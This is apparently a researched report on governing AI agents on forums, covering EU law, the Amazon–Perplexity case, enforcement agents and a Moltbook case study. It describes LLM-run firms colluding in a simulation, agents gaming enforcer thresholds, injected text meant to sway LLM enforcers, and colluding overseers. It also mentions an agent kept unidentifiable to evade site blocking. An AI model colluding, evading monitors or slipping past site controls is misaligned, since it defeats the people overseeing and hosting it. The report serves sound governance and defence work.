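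Article 50 of the EU AI Act is broader. Since 2 August 2026, companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people have had to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Amendments adopted in 2026 gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add these marks.

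Another part of Article 50 applies to deployers, who use AI systems professionally. When they publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest, they must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. The clinic's announcement could fall under this rule. The approval that R5 requires would probably count as review, but the clinic would still have to take editorial responsibility for the text.

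Someone who uses an agent for purely personal purposes isn't a deployer under the Act, but a person who builds an agent and puts it into service may count as its provider, which leaves some doubt about hobbyists' status. In any case, Article 50 deals with whether people know they are talking to AI. It doesn't require an agent to name its operator.

### What platforms owe to operators

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, regulates how platforms treat the people and organisations that use them. Three of its articles affect the governance of agents:

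- Article 14 requires online services to explain their restrictions and moderation methods in clear language. The terms must also be publicly available in a machine-readable format.
- Article 17 requires a service that hosts users' content to give specific reasons when it removes or demotes a post or suspends an account for breaking the law or its terms. It must also disclose any use of automation in the decision.
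- Article 20 requires platforms to let users complain about such decisions free of charge for at least six months. Software alone may not decide the complaint.

Article 14 already gives platforms a legal reason to publish rules that software can read. It doesn't specify a format, so an ordinary web page may be enough, and an agent could still have to interpret prose. A list of rules like Mastodon's would serve agents better.

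The rights under these articles belong to people and organisations, so the operator, not the agent, can demand reasons. A platform owes no reasons under Article 17 if it has no electronic contact details for the user, or if it removed deceptive commercial content sent in bulk. The first exception gives honest operators an incentive to leave working contact details. The second means a platform doesn't have to explain each removal to a spammer.

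Article 20 generally exempts companies with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover of no more than €10 million, but Articles 14 and 17 do not. A small commercial forum with European users would therefore still have to publish its rules and explain its bans.

### Can a user let an agent into a site that forbids it?

An operator may argue that an agent needs only the account holder's permission. Amazon challenged this argument in November 2025, when it sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser has an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products were not welcome. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

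In March 2026, a federal district judge in California temporarily barred the assistant from customers' accounts. She found strong evidence that it entered them with the user's permission "but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. She also found Amazon likely to win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking.

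The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the decision depended on how the assistant works. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers return instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The court therefore concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers, and that the assistant was a tool.

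The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability, according to McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*.

The court considered only whether Amazon was likely to win under the CFAA and a similar California law. It did not decide that a user's permission overrides a site's ban, and it left open claims based on contracts or other wrongs. In a footnote, it said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service with users. The result could differ for a company whose agent acted with more autonomy or whose own servers contacted the site directly.

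In comments added to McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman points out that if every site can ban agents in its terms, people could unknowingly break contracts whenever they use an agent. But Amazon had stated its wishes clearly, and website owners need some legal support against hostile traffic. Goldman sees no easy way to satisfy both concerns. Published permissions that agents can read would at least reduce accidental breaches.

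The Ninth Circuit rejected a further request from Amazon on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. In the latest ruling, a district judge removed parts of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, as Eslinger reported on 1 December in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026). The ruling doesn't mean Amazon has won those claims. Under the appeals court's reasoning, they would be stronger if the mobile version connects to Amazon from Perplexity's servers.

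After the August decision, the operator is the more promising person for the example forum to hold responsible when an agent works through the operator's own computer. The forum should therefore put R1 to R5 in the terms operators accept when they open an account. The forum would probably block an agent long before it sued anyone, as Amazon did in a dispute with Meta. On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

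Amazon also complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing. A provider has little reason to identify its agent to a site that will use the information to block it, and signed requests don't change that. The example forum is in a better position to ask for identification because it admits agents that follow its rules. It could allow the full ten posts an hour to agents that sign their requests and have a reachable operator, and two an hour to all others.

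## What can enforcement agents do, and where do they fail?

A forum that allows some agents ten posts an hour and others two still needs something to count the posts and respond to the eleventh. An enforcement agent could do up to five things about it:

- Observe: it counts the account's posts over the past sixty minutes.
- Judge: it decides whether the latest post breaks R2.
- Intervene: it blocks or hides the post.
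- Sanction: it slows the account down for a day.
- Report: it tells the operator what happened and leaves a record for the moderators.

Few enforcers do all five. ClueBot NG reverts vandalism and reports it, but Wikipedia's administrators decide whom to block. This division is sensible because a program that misjudges a post does less harm if it can't also ban the author.

*Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proposes dedicated agents that watch messages, flag or block them, refer cases to people and keep records. Its main argument for a separate layer is that an ordinary agent sees only its own part of a conversation. If ten accounts on the example forum each post the same advertisement once, none breaks R2, and only an enforcer that sees all ten posts can notice the campaign.

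### Where an enforcer can sit

An enforcer can stand between the agent and the platform. Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004), in *AMELI*, built software of this kind for electronic institutions, which are environments that define agents' roles, what they may say at each stage of an activity and what they then owe each other. An agent in such an institution can't contact other agents directly. It has to go through its governor, a program that the institution assigns to it:

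1. The agent asks its governor to pass on a message.
2. The governor forwards the message to a scene manager, which runs the current activity, such as an auction.
3. The scene manager checks the message against the rules of the activity and what has happened so far.
4. If the message is valid, the recipients' governors deliver it. If not, the sender's governor reports the failure.

In a demonstration market, a buyer, BIGWire, tried to bid for 0 units at €18, and the scene manager rejected the bid. Governors also track obligations. When a buyer accepts an offer, its governor records the debt and deletes the record once the buyer has paid. But a governor can't make the buyer pay, so obligations still need sanctions.

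A governor on the example forum could regiment R3 and R4, but it would not affect an agent that logged in through the ordinary website and posed as a person.

*Governing Agents on the Web* (Charpenay, Baldoni and colleagues, 2023) considers looser arrangements, using the example of a simplified system for allocating donated organs. Agents for hospitals with patients negotiate with agents for hospitals with donors. An earlier version of the system used governors to prevent violations, but in the new one agents can break the rules and the institution responds.

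Under one rule, a hospital's agent must not accept an organ if it has already received a better-matched offer. The monitoring software records each offer and its match quality. If an agent receives an offer with a match of 0.9 and later confirms one of 0.7, the software records a violation. The institution may then revoke the certificate that the agent needs to confirm or reject offers, which shuts it out of future allocations.

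The institution itself could take four forms, which have rough equivalents on the forum:

| Form | What it sees | What it can do | On the example forum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read-only server | Requests for the rules | Publish and change the rules | A page or manifest with R1 to R5 |
| Read-write server | Decisions that need its certificate | Record violations and refuse certificates | A server that issues a permit for each post |
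| Proxy | Every message that passes through it | Block or alter messages | A gateway for all agent traffic |
| Servient, which both sends and answers requests | Whatever other agents send it or let it see | Question, warn and sanction, if others cooperate | An enforcement agent with its own account |

The read-write server works best if each certificate covers only one offer, because agents must then return for every decision and the server builds a history. The server still depends on honest information. Charpenay and colleagues mention that a hospital might submit false details to improve its chances, and the match scores would then make a violation look like compliance.

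The paper compares these designs conceptually but doesn't test them. According to the paper, a proxy can later redirect agents to a looser system, but agents that already deal with each other directly would need re-engineering before a proxy could mediate between them. A new forum would therefore benefit from starting with a proxy.

### Enforcers among the participants

Agents can also police each other. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) presents this as a way to regulate a system without reducing agents' autonomy as regimentation does. It can also mean the platform doesn't have to monitor everything itself. But according to *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015), the agents' programmers then have to build the monitoring and enforcement, while the alternative, a single central monitor, scales poorly as the number of agents grows.

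Agents also need a reason to monitor others. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016) proposes rewarding an agent only when it discovers a violation. This avoids rewarding agents that only claim to have looked. But if nearly everyone obeys, monitoring agents earn almost nothing and may stop. The reward also gives agents a reason to invent violations, unless someone checks their reports.

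Agents can have a reason to file false reports even when reporting earns no reward. In the simplest mechanism that Ye and Steinhardt study, before they turn to more robust ones, the system removes any agent that another agent reports, and that agent earns nothing afterwards. The agents compete for a limited total, so one can gain by getting a rival removed. On the example forum, a report should at most start an investigation.

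*Enforcement Agents* (2025) tested enforcer agents that took part in a simulation of surveillance drones. Each enforcer watched nearby drones and switched any that ignored an enemy back to proper behaviour. One enforcer improved results slightly and two improved them significantly, which suggests that coverage matters. A forum can't directly repair an agent that someone else runs, so it has to persuade the operator to fix it.

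An enforcement agent with its own account also needs exemptions from the forum's rules. R3 would prevent it from privately warning an ordinary member, and R2 would limit it to ten public warnings an hour.

### How large does a penalty have to be?

A platform can use the comparison between an agent's gain and the expected penalty to work out how large the penalty must be. Let g be the gain from one violation, p the probability that the platform detects it, and s the cost of the sanction to the operator. A self-interested agent complies if:

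p × s > g

If each violation is worth 1 to an account (g) and the platform detects 30% of violations (p = 0.3), the sanction s must exceed 1 ÷ 0.3, or 3.33, to make violations unprofitable. If the sanction is a ban, an account commits an average of 3.33 violations before it loses access, so the access it loses must be worth more than the 3.33 it gains.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same condition for companies that collude. In that version, g is the extra profit from a round of collusion, and s is the expected loss from fines and suspension.

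Now suppose the operator can replace a banned account for 0.5. A ban then can't cost the operator more than 0.5, while an average account earns 3.33. No detection rate is high enough to deter the operator, because even if the platform detected every violation, the expected sanction would be 0.5 and the gain would still be 1.

The forum has to change one of the other numbers. With p still at 0.3, it could raise the cost of a new account above 3.33, perhaps through a deposit or a credential that each person can get only once, or it could reduce the gain from a violation to below 0.15. A probation period helps with both, because a new account that can post only once a day is less useful to a spammer and takes longer to replace. Blocking a post before anyone sees it removes most of the gain.

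Wrongful punishment also weakens deterrence. If the forum sanctions compliant agents with probability q, obeying only reduces the risk of a sanction from p to q, and the condition becomes (p − q) × s > g. With p at 0.3 and q at 0.1, s has to exceed 5g instead of 3.33g.

These calculations assume that somebody knows the penalty and responds to it. Even if an LLM agent loses track of a rule, its operator may fix the agent after losing an account that was expensive to replace.

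### What a 1% error rate means on a busy forum

Suppose the example forum has grown to 100,000 posts a day, and 1% of them break a rule. An enforcer catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags only 1% of the other posts:

| | Breaks a rule | Complies | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 900 | 990 | 1,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 98,010 | 98,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

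Only 48% of the enforcer's flags are correct. The enforcer is fairly accurate on both violations and compliant posts, but compliant posts outnumber violations 99 to 1, so flagging even a small share of them produces many wrong flags.

**Automatic bans.** An enforcer that banned the author of every flagged post would punish compliant posts slightly more often than violations. The busiest honest agents would face the highest risk of a wrongful ban. An agent that posts ten times an hour makes 240 posts a day and, if the errors are independent, has a 91% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once that day. An automatic response should therefore be mild and easy to reverse, such as hiding a post until someone reviews it.

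**Human review.** If a moderator needs one minute per flag, reviewing 1,890 flags a day takes 31.5 hours, or full-time work for about four people. A volunteer forum doesn't have that much moderator time, so it has to reserve human review for the decisions that matter most, such as suspensions. Moderators who see the enforcer's verdict first may start to approve it out of habit. Hiding the verdict in some cases would show whether they are still judging for themselves.

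**Appeals** take less staff time than reviewing every flag because many people never appeal, but this can leave mistakes uncorrected. An operator may not notice for days that the forum has hidden a clinic's announcement, which may be useless by then. EU law gives many users a right to complain, but a complaint can't restore the lost time. The number of successful appeals also doesn't measure the enforcer's error rate, since it leaves out mistakes that nobody appealed.

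Reviewing flags and hearing ordinary appeals against them won't find the 100 violations that the enforcer missed. Moderators could check a random sample of unflagged posts, but 1,000 of those would contain only about one violation. Reports from members can find some of the missed violations with less work, as long as moderators allow for malicious reports.

The forum can make a much larger share of its flags correct. If the enforcer wrongly flagged only 0.1% of compliant posts and still caught 90% of violations, 90% of its flags would be correct. In practice, it would probably miss more violations, as ClueBot NG did when its developers reduced its false positives. The forum could also use the original enforcer only where violations are common. In a group of new accounts where 10% of posts break a rule, 91% of its flags would be correct.

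A second enforcer could check the first one's flags. If both had to agree and their errors were independent, they would catch 810 violations and wrongly flag about 10 posts. Two enforcers built on the same model would probably share many mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

### How well do guard agents judge?

A guard agent is an enforcement agent that checks another agent's actions against written rules. It usually works on the operator's side, but its results give an idea of how a platform's enforcer might perform.

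*GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to turn rules into code that checks another agent's actions. The guard reads the rules, the user's request and a log of what the agent proposes to do. It then writes a plan, converts the plan into a short program and runs it. The result determines whether the action is allowed.

They tested the guard on two sets of cases. In 316 hospital cases, a physician, nurse or administrator asked an agent for information, and the guard had to decide whether that role could see the necessary records. In 200 web cases, it applied six rules, such as a ban on renting a car without a driver's licence. The table shows the results with GPT-4:

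| Method | Hospital accuracy | Web accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules in the agent's own prompt | 81.0% | 77.5% |
| A model that judges without writing code | 97.5% | 82.5% |
| GuardAgent | 98.7% | 90.0% |

Putting the rules in the prompt also interfered with the agent's work. It correctly completed only 3.2% of the permitted hospital requests, although the researchers had chosen questions it could answer without the rules.

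GuardAgent's use of code prevented some lenient judgements. In one case, a nurse asked for information that required the diagnosis database, which nurses weren't allowed to use. The model that judged without code added the database to the nurse's permissions and let the request through. GuardAgent checked the request against the actual list of permissions and refused it.

About half of the test cases were violations, a far higher share than on most forums. With Llama 3.3, the guard's web accuracy was 93.0%, and its precision and recall imply that it denied 8 of the 100 permitted actions. (The paper reports that this guard left every permitted task unaffected, which is hard to reconcile with those denials.) At the same rates, it would correctly flag 940 of the busy forum's posts and wrongly flag 7,920, so only 11% of its flags would be correct.

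*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) describes a guard that extracts individual rules from long policy documents, rewrites vague ones so that software can check them, and groups them by action. When an agent proposes an action, the guard looks up the relevant rules, gathers evidence about each and runs a formal check. It gives some rules more weight than others, because treating every extracted rule as absolute would cause too many false alarms.

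ShieldAgent was tested on about 3,000 records of agents at work in six web environments, some compliant and some rule-breaking. It wrongly flagged 4.8% of the compliant cases and identified 90.1% of the violated rules. In the same test, GuardAgent wrongly flagged 12.5% of compliant cases on average, much more than its original results with GPT-4 suggested. A guard's error rate on one set of rules is a poor guide to its performance on another.

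If ShieldAgent kept its 4.8% error rate on the busy forum and caught 90% of violations, 16% of its flags would be correct. This is a rough estimate, because everyday posts may be easier to judge than the benchmark's cases and newer models would probably do better.

Running the guard on every post would also be slow and expensive. It took a little over 30 seconds per case and made about ten queries to GPT-4o. If each post needed as much work, the forum would have to run about 38 copies around the clock and pay for a million queries a day, which is another reason to use such a guard only for doubtful posts.

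Chen and colleagues also let the guard give an agent feedback during its tasks. In an environment modelled on Reddit, the share of completed tasks that complied with the policies rose from 45.9% to 60.2%. This was the best result among the methods they compared, but about four in ten completed tasks still broke a policy.

### An experiment with published sanctions

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether sanctions would work better than a written prohibition. In their simulated market, two companies, each run by an LLM, repeatedly decided how much of each of two products to make. Earlier research had found that such agents could learn to divide a market, with each company specialising in one product, even though they couldn't talk to each other.

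The researchers compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each:

- No rules: the agents simply tried to maximise profit.
- Rules in the prompt: the agents received a text that prohibited collusion and warned that someone might be monitoring them.
- A governance graph: a published file set out the sanctions, what would trigger them and how a company could return to good standing.

The graph's sanctions escalated from a warning to fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a company's profit for the round, and then to a suspension that stopped its production for several rounds. Warnings and suspensions expired. A fined company could earn credits by competing properly for two rounds and spend them to reduce its fines.

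The enforcer was ordinary code. One part looked for suspicious patterns, such as a company concentrating on one product. Another applied sanctions and could use only the steps listed in the published file.

| Condition | Average collusion (0 to 4) | Runs with severe collusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No rules | 3.1 | 50.0% |
| Rules in the prompt | 3.0 | 44.4% |
| Governance graph | 1.8 | 5.6% |

The graph reduced collusion for all six model combinations tested. The written prohibition made no reliable difference, and when GPT-5 Mini ran two companies, collusion was higher with the prohibition than without it.

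The threat of sanctions didn't deter everyone. The enforcer acted in 81 of the 90 governed runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines. It suspended companies only 12 times and refused 244 requests for suspension because the suspicious pattern hadn't lasted long enough. The agents seem to have changed their behavior mostly after mild sanctions.

It is less clear why they changed. Under the graph, each company also received a notice every round with its current status and advice such as "Diversify across commodities", while the prohibition came with no such feedback. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the reminders and advice rather than the fines. A fourth condition with the same notices but no fines would have helped separate their effects.

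The enforcer and the researchers also used similar measures of collusion, based on how far companies specialised and how concentrated each market was. An agent could learn to stay just below the enforcer's thresholds and still restrict competition in a way that neither measure caught, a limitation that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge.

A social platform would be a harder test, because the two companies in the experiment couldn't leave the market and return under new names, and all their decisions were visible. The researchers suggest adapting the graph to forum moderation but haven't tried it. I think the experiment is good evidence that a rule in a prompt only weakly restrains an agent with a reason to break it, and weaker evidence that the same ladder would work on a forum.

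### Graduated sanctions

Communities were starting with small penalties long before software existed. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had long managed shared resources, such as pastures and irrigation systems. These communities tended to use graduated sanctions, which start mild and become harsher if someone keeps breaking the rules. A first breach may be a mistake or an emergency, and a mild response makes it easier for the person to start complying again.

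R5 would suit this approach, because the server has to rely on the operator's word that a person approved a health post. The forum could publish the following ladder for false confirmations:

| State | Who approves the agent's health posts | What moves the agent up | Way back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active | Its operator | A first false confirmation | |
| Warned | Its operator | A second within 30 days | 30 days without a breach |
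| Supervised | A moderator | Bypassing the moderator | Ten accepted posts |
| Suspended | Nobody, because it can't post | | The operator explains and fixes the problem |

The operator can see exactly what the next breach will cost, and the supervised state deals directly with the problem.

A ladder also limits the damage from wrong flags. If an enforcer wrongly flags 1% of compliant posts, an account that makes five compliant posts a day has about a 30% chance of at least one wrong flag in a week, but only about a 0.5% chance of three or more. This again assumes independent errors. An enforcer that misunderstands a dialect or a medical term may flag the same innocent person repeatedly, so a moderator should read the posts before the account reaches the top of the ladder.

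The main weakness of escalating penalties is that the first one, a warning, does almost nothing to a violator. An operator with 1,000 accounts could break a rule once from each and receive only warnings. The forum therefore has to count breaches by operator wherever it can identify one, and new accounts without a known operator should start with fewer privileges. The forum should also be able to go straight to a harsher penalty when an agent does something dangerous, such as recommending a lethal dose.

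### Manipulated and colluding enforcers

An enforcer built on a language model has to read material from the accounts it judges, and that material can contain text meant to influence the verdict, much as a rule file can contain hidden commands for a visiting agent. Ordinary code that counts posts or looks up a recipient isn't vulnerable to this. Where the forum needs a model, it can limit the damage by letting the model return only a verdict and a reason, with no power to change rules, lift sanctions or ban anyone.

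Violators can also manipulate an enforcer without messaging it directly, for example by filing enough reports against a rival to trigger a sanction. A forum that counts reports should give little weight to twenty reports from accounts that may share an operator.

Collusion is a risk when interested parties supply the enforcers. A company that runs a marketing agent on the forum could also volunteer an enforcement agent, which could then overlook the marketing agent's advertisements and report those of competitors. The forum could require every enforcer to name its operator, and assign cases at random so that enforcers can't choose whom they judge.

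Enforcers may also fail together without any such arrangement. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite warnings from other researchers that correlated failures, and even collusion between overseers, can arise while each agent appears to follow its own rules. If one model writes the posts and another copy of it checks them, the checker may accept the same bad argument. Using different models should help, but it is not a dependable safeguard on its own. In the experiment, pairs of companies run by different models colluded about as much as pairs run by the same model.

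Enforcement can also intrude on people's privacy. To enforce R3, the server needs to know only that an agent is writing to someone who isn't a moderator. Giving an enforcer the text of every private message would add little and would create a serious risk if someone took control of the enforcer.

### Who checks the enforcer?

A good record makes an enforcer easier to check. In the governance-graph experiment, the software recorded the rule, the evidence and the step in the published graph behind each sanction, in a log that allows additions but no deletions. It also recorded a digital fingerprint of the governance file, so that any later change to the rules could be detected.

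A log like this can show that the enforcer followed its instructions, but not that its judgements were correct. It also omits violations the enforcer missed. To find both kinds of error, moderators could regularly give the enforcer posts whose correct verdicts they know, without publishing them to members. If an enforcer that normally catches 90 of 100 test violations suddenly catches 75, something has probably changed, perhaps after an update to the model. The test should also include harmless posts, because an enforcer that flags everything would catch all 100 violations.

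The forum can limit the enforcer's actions as it limits other agents'. If the enforcer normally suspends five accounts a day, the server could stop it at twenty and call a moderator. This would stop an enforcer that had been hijacked or broken by a faulty update before it suspended half the forum's members. The enforcer should still be able to hide posts temporarily after it reaches the limit. Otherwise, an attacker could provoke enough suspensions to reach the limit and then post freely.

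Charpenay and colleagues discuss who should be able to challenge an institution's decisions. If the institution is an identifiable participant, others can hold it to account. For example, a hospital that waits too long for an organ could question the institution, and the dispute could lead to a correction or a change in the rules. To govern the governance itself, they suggest rules about rule-making, oversight while the system runs, and logs for later audits. They admit that this is much harder to do well across the web than to describe.

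Adding another agent to watch the enforcer may catch some errors, but somebody then has to watch that agent. On the example forum, the chain should end with moderators who can reverse sanctions and switch off the enforcer, and the members should be able to replace those moderators. In the long-lasting communities Ostrom studied, the monitors were similarly either users of the resource or accountable to the users.

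## What happened on Moltbook, a social network built for agents?

Moltbook is a social network on which only agents are supposed to post. It works much like Reddit. Agents write posts in topic-based communities called submolts, comment on each other's posts and vote, while people watch. The technologist Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026 (Lichtenberg, *Meet Matt Schlicht, the man behind AI’s latest Pandora’s box*, 2026). More than 150,000 agents registered within three days, and their posts about machine consciousness and a crustacean-themed religion soon made headlines.

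Meta bought the site in March, and it was still running in October. By then, posts about consciousness and religion had become rarer, and posts about agent engineering and security more common. Several of September's most popular posts were about permissions, including whether a person's approval should expire.

### How agents joined and received their rules

An owner starts by telling their agent to read an instruction file called skill.md. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, describe how an agent joins and takes part:

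1. The agent registers through Moltbook's API and receives a key, a secret code that identifies its account.
2. The owner claims the account by confirming an email address and publishing a post on X.
3. The agent adds Moltbook to its "heartbeat", a list of tasks that the OpenClaw software runs through every 30 minutes by default.
4. At each heartbeat, the agent fetches a second file, heartbeat.md, from Moltbook's server and follows it. The file tells the agent to check the feed and perhaps to comment or post.

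A third file, rules.md, appeared during the first weeks. It set posting limits and restricted new agents' access to communities.

Coding agents often broke project rules because they never opened the file containing them. Moltbook's design avoids this problem by having agents fetch their instructions repeatedly, so a change can reach every active agent within about an hour.

It also gives Moltbook much more power than a permission manifest would, because an agent that fetches heartbeat.md and follows it accepts new tasks as well as limits. Anyone who took over Moltbook's server could have sent commands to software running on thousands of people's computers.

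### Which rules did the server enforce?

Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first 40 days. They also compared 41 archived copies of the site's instruction files, found six changes and checked how agents' behaviour shifted after each. The last two rows of the table draw on *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), an analysis of the site by the Brazilian magazine Exame.

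| Rule or instruction | How Moltbook applied it | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posting limits and content filters | As hard constraints | Behaviour changed immediately |
| "Upvote good posts", "stay on topic" | As advice | Agents ignored it until it became a step in the checklist |
| Solve a puzzle meant for machines | The server can hold a post until the agent solves it | A person can have a program solve it with a model's help |
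| Have a person claim the account | Through an email address and a post on X | 7.3% of registered agents had a verified owner on 1 October |

The first row is weak evidence that agents obey rules. If a server rejects posts above a limit, fewer posts appear whether or not the agents have read the limit. The second row is more informative, because the server didn't force agents to vote, and they followed the advice only after it was on the list of things to do.

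These are before-and-after comparisons with no control group, because every agent received the new files at about the same time. For example, daily posts halved after Moltbook redesigned the heartbeat at the start of March, but owners might also have been losing interest.

The posting limit seems to have become less reliable since then. Moltbook's public limit is one post every 30 minutes, or 48 a day. Exame found three accounts that posted about every three minutes, and one called "vina" averaged 410 posts a day. The magazine couldn't establish whether these accounts had exemptions or Moltbook had stopped applying the limit. An honest agent that read the rule would therefore keep to 48 posts a day while the busiest accounts posted more than eight times as many.

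### Who moderated the site?

Schlicht has said that he wrote none of Moltbook's code and had his AI assistant, Clawd Clawderberg, build the site, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'*. He told NBC News shortly after the launch that the assistant also moderated the site, deleting spam and hiding the posts of abusive accounts without his involvement.

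That is a claim by the site's founder, and there seems to be no public log of what the assistant removed, under which rule, or how often it was wrong. In the data that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected, Moltbook flagged 10.0% of posts and 1.1% of comments as spam, but the flags don't show whether the assistant, a simple filter or a person applied them.

Moderation also had gaps. At the time of an interview on 2 February, Schlicht had not yet built anything to stop agents from leaking their owners' private data, according to TBPN Digest's *Matt Schlicht built Moltbook in a weekend* (2026). Zerhoudi and colleagues later found posts that exposed credentials such as API keys and login tokens, and reported that such material stayed up.

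People kept control of the larger decisions. The site's operators took it offline after a security breach and reset every agent's key.

It is harder to tell whether they stopped a flood of comments in early February. Li (2026) found in *The Moltbook Illusion* that four accounts had written 32% of the comments in a two-week sample. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests a script. Their share then fell to 0.5%, and Li credits action by the platform. But nearly all of their comments came on a single day, 5 February, so whoever ran the accounts may have finished by then. The 32% is also doubtful for the whole site, because Li's sample contained about 447,000 comments, while Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 2.2 million on one day that same week.

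### How many agents were there?

Days after the launch, researchers at the security company Wiz discovered that Moltbook had left its database open to the public. The database held keys for 1.5 million agents, more than 35,000 email addresses and thousands of private messages. Anyone with an agent's key could post as that agent. Moltbook was offline for about 44 hours while its operators fixed the fault.

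The database also showed that about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. A typical owner probably had far fewer, because nothing stopped one person from registering thousands of accounts with a short script. The total was therefore a poor measure of how many separately run agents were on the site, and a worse one of how many people had chosen to take part.

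Later figures show a similar gap. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed more than 4 million posts and found about 185,000 active agents. In October, Moltbook reported 2.92 million registered agents, of which 214,000 had a verified owner.

Meta was apparently interested in Moltbook for its link between agents and owners. The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents* quotes an executive describing it as a registry in which agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". Meta didn't disclose the price, and Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr joined its Superintelligence Labs. If the October figures are right, the registry covers about one registered account in fourteen. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes the link to a person as optional, which would explain why so many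 accounts lack one.

### Were the agents acting alone?

People could influence what appeared on Moltbook. Huamani reported that some seemed to be posing as agents. An owner could also tell an agent what to post, or give it a personality that made certain posts likely. According to *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026), owners configure their agents in files on their own machines, and nobody can see those files from Moltbook.

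Li tried to detect human influence from the timing of posts. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at regular intervals, while a person prompts an agent at irregular times. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by their average length. Four gaps of four hours give a value of 0, and gaps of one, one, one and thirteen hours give a value above 1. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li treats as a sign of autonomy. Another 54.8% scored above 1, which Li treats as a sign of human influence, and the rest were unclear.

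These percentages are rough because an autonomous agent can post irregularly when its owner closes a laptop at night, and a script can publish a person's text exactly on the hour. Li used the shutdown as a check, since owners had to reconnect their agents afterwards. But the paper is inconsistent about whether the irregular or the regular accounts returned first, so the check provides little evidence. The paper also leaves out more than 46,000 agents that posted too little to classify.

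Li traced the history of six widely reported themes and found that none began with an account that looked clearly autonomous. Agents often wrote about "my human", which many readers found striking, but the phrase appeared in Moltbook's own instruction file.

Still, an agent can produce this kind of material without a person writing it. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* reports that the blogger's own copy of Claude took part and wrote comments much like the others. It joined at his request, though, and one agent can't show what share of the posts had a similar origin.

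A few accounts also produced much of the content. In Exame's sample, the ten most active accounts wrote 6% of posts during the early excitement and 52% between June and September. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia point out that activity is very uneven in human communities too, so concentration alone isn't a sign of manipulation. But a handful of owners can still determine what counts of Moltbook posts appear to show about agents.

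### How often did agents object to each other's behaviour?

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, examined 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents to learn how often agents urged others to act and how others responded. They found that 18.4% of posts contained language that could prompt action, and that these posts drew a higher proportion of warnings than other posts. Most replies were neutral, and among the rest, endorsements were more common than warnings.

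The study classified posts and replies by searching for keywords. A post counted as urging action if it contained even one word such as "use", "run" or "should", so a harmless remark about which model an agent used could qualify. A reply counted as enforcing a norm if it contained a term such as "unsafe" or "risky". An agent that agreed with a post about unsafe software could therefore be counted as warning its author. Developers also train language models to caution people about risks, so even a real warning might reflect that training rather than a norm that had developed on Moltbook.

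Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a clearer case in *MoltNet*. In February, agents flooded the site with posts in a format called mbc-20, which created units of a digital token. These made up 57.2% of the roughly one million posts in the study, and 96.0% of all posts on 9 February. They appeared in 47 of the 160 communities unrelated to cryptocurrency.

Agents in these 160 communities wrote 886 posts about the flood. Feng and colleagues classified 217 as strong complaints, such as "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam", and 88 as milder ones. The other 581 mentioned the flood without judgement. Some complaints came from communities that the token posts had never reached. The researchers interpret these complaints as enforcement across community boundaries, but they could also be ordinary commentary on the biggest event on the site.

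The same study found recurring patterns of posts in 130 of 189 communities and treated them as norms. Some of those patterns were the token posts that drew complaints, so the measure counts both these posts and the customs they disrupted as norms. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.5% of communities contained every topic in roughly equal proportions. A community can have a familiar style of post without staying on topic, but then its members weren't enforcing the most basic rule, which is to keep to the community's subject.

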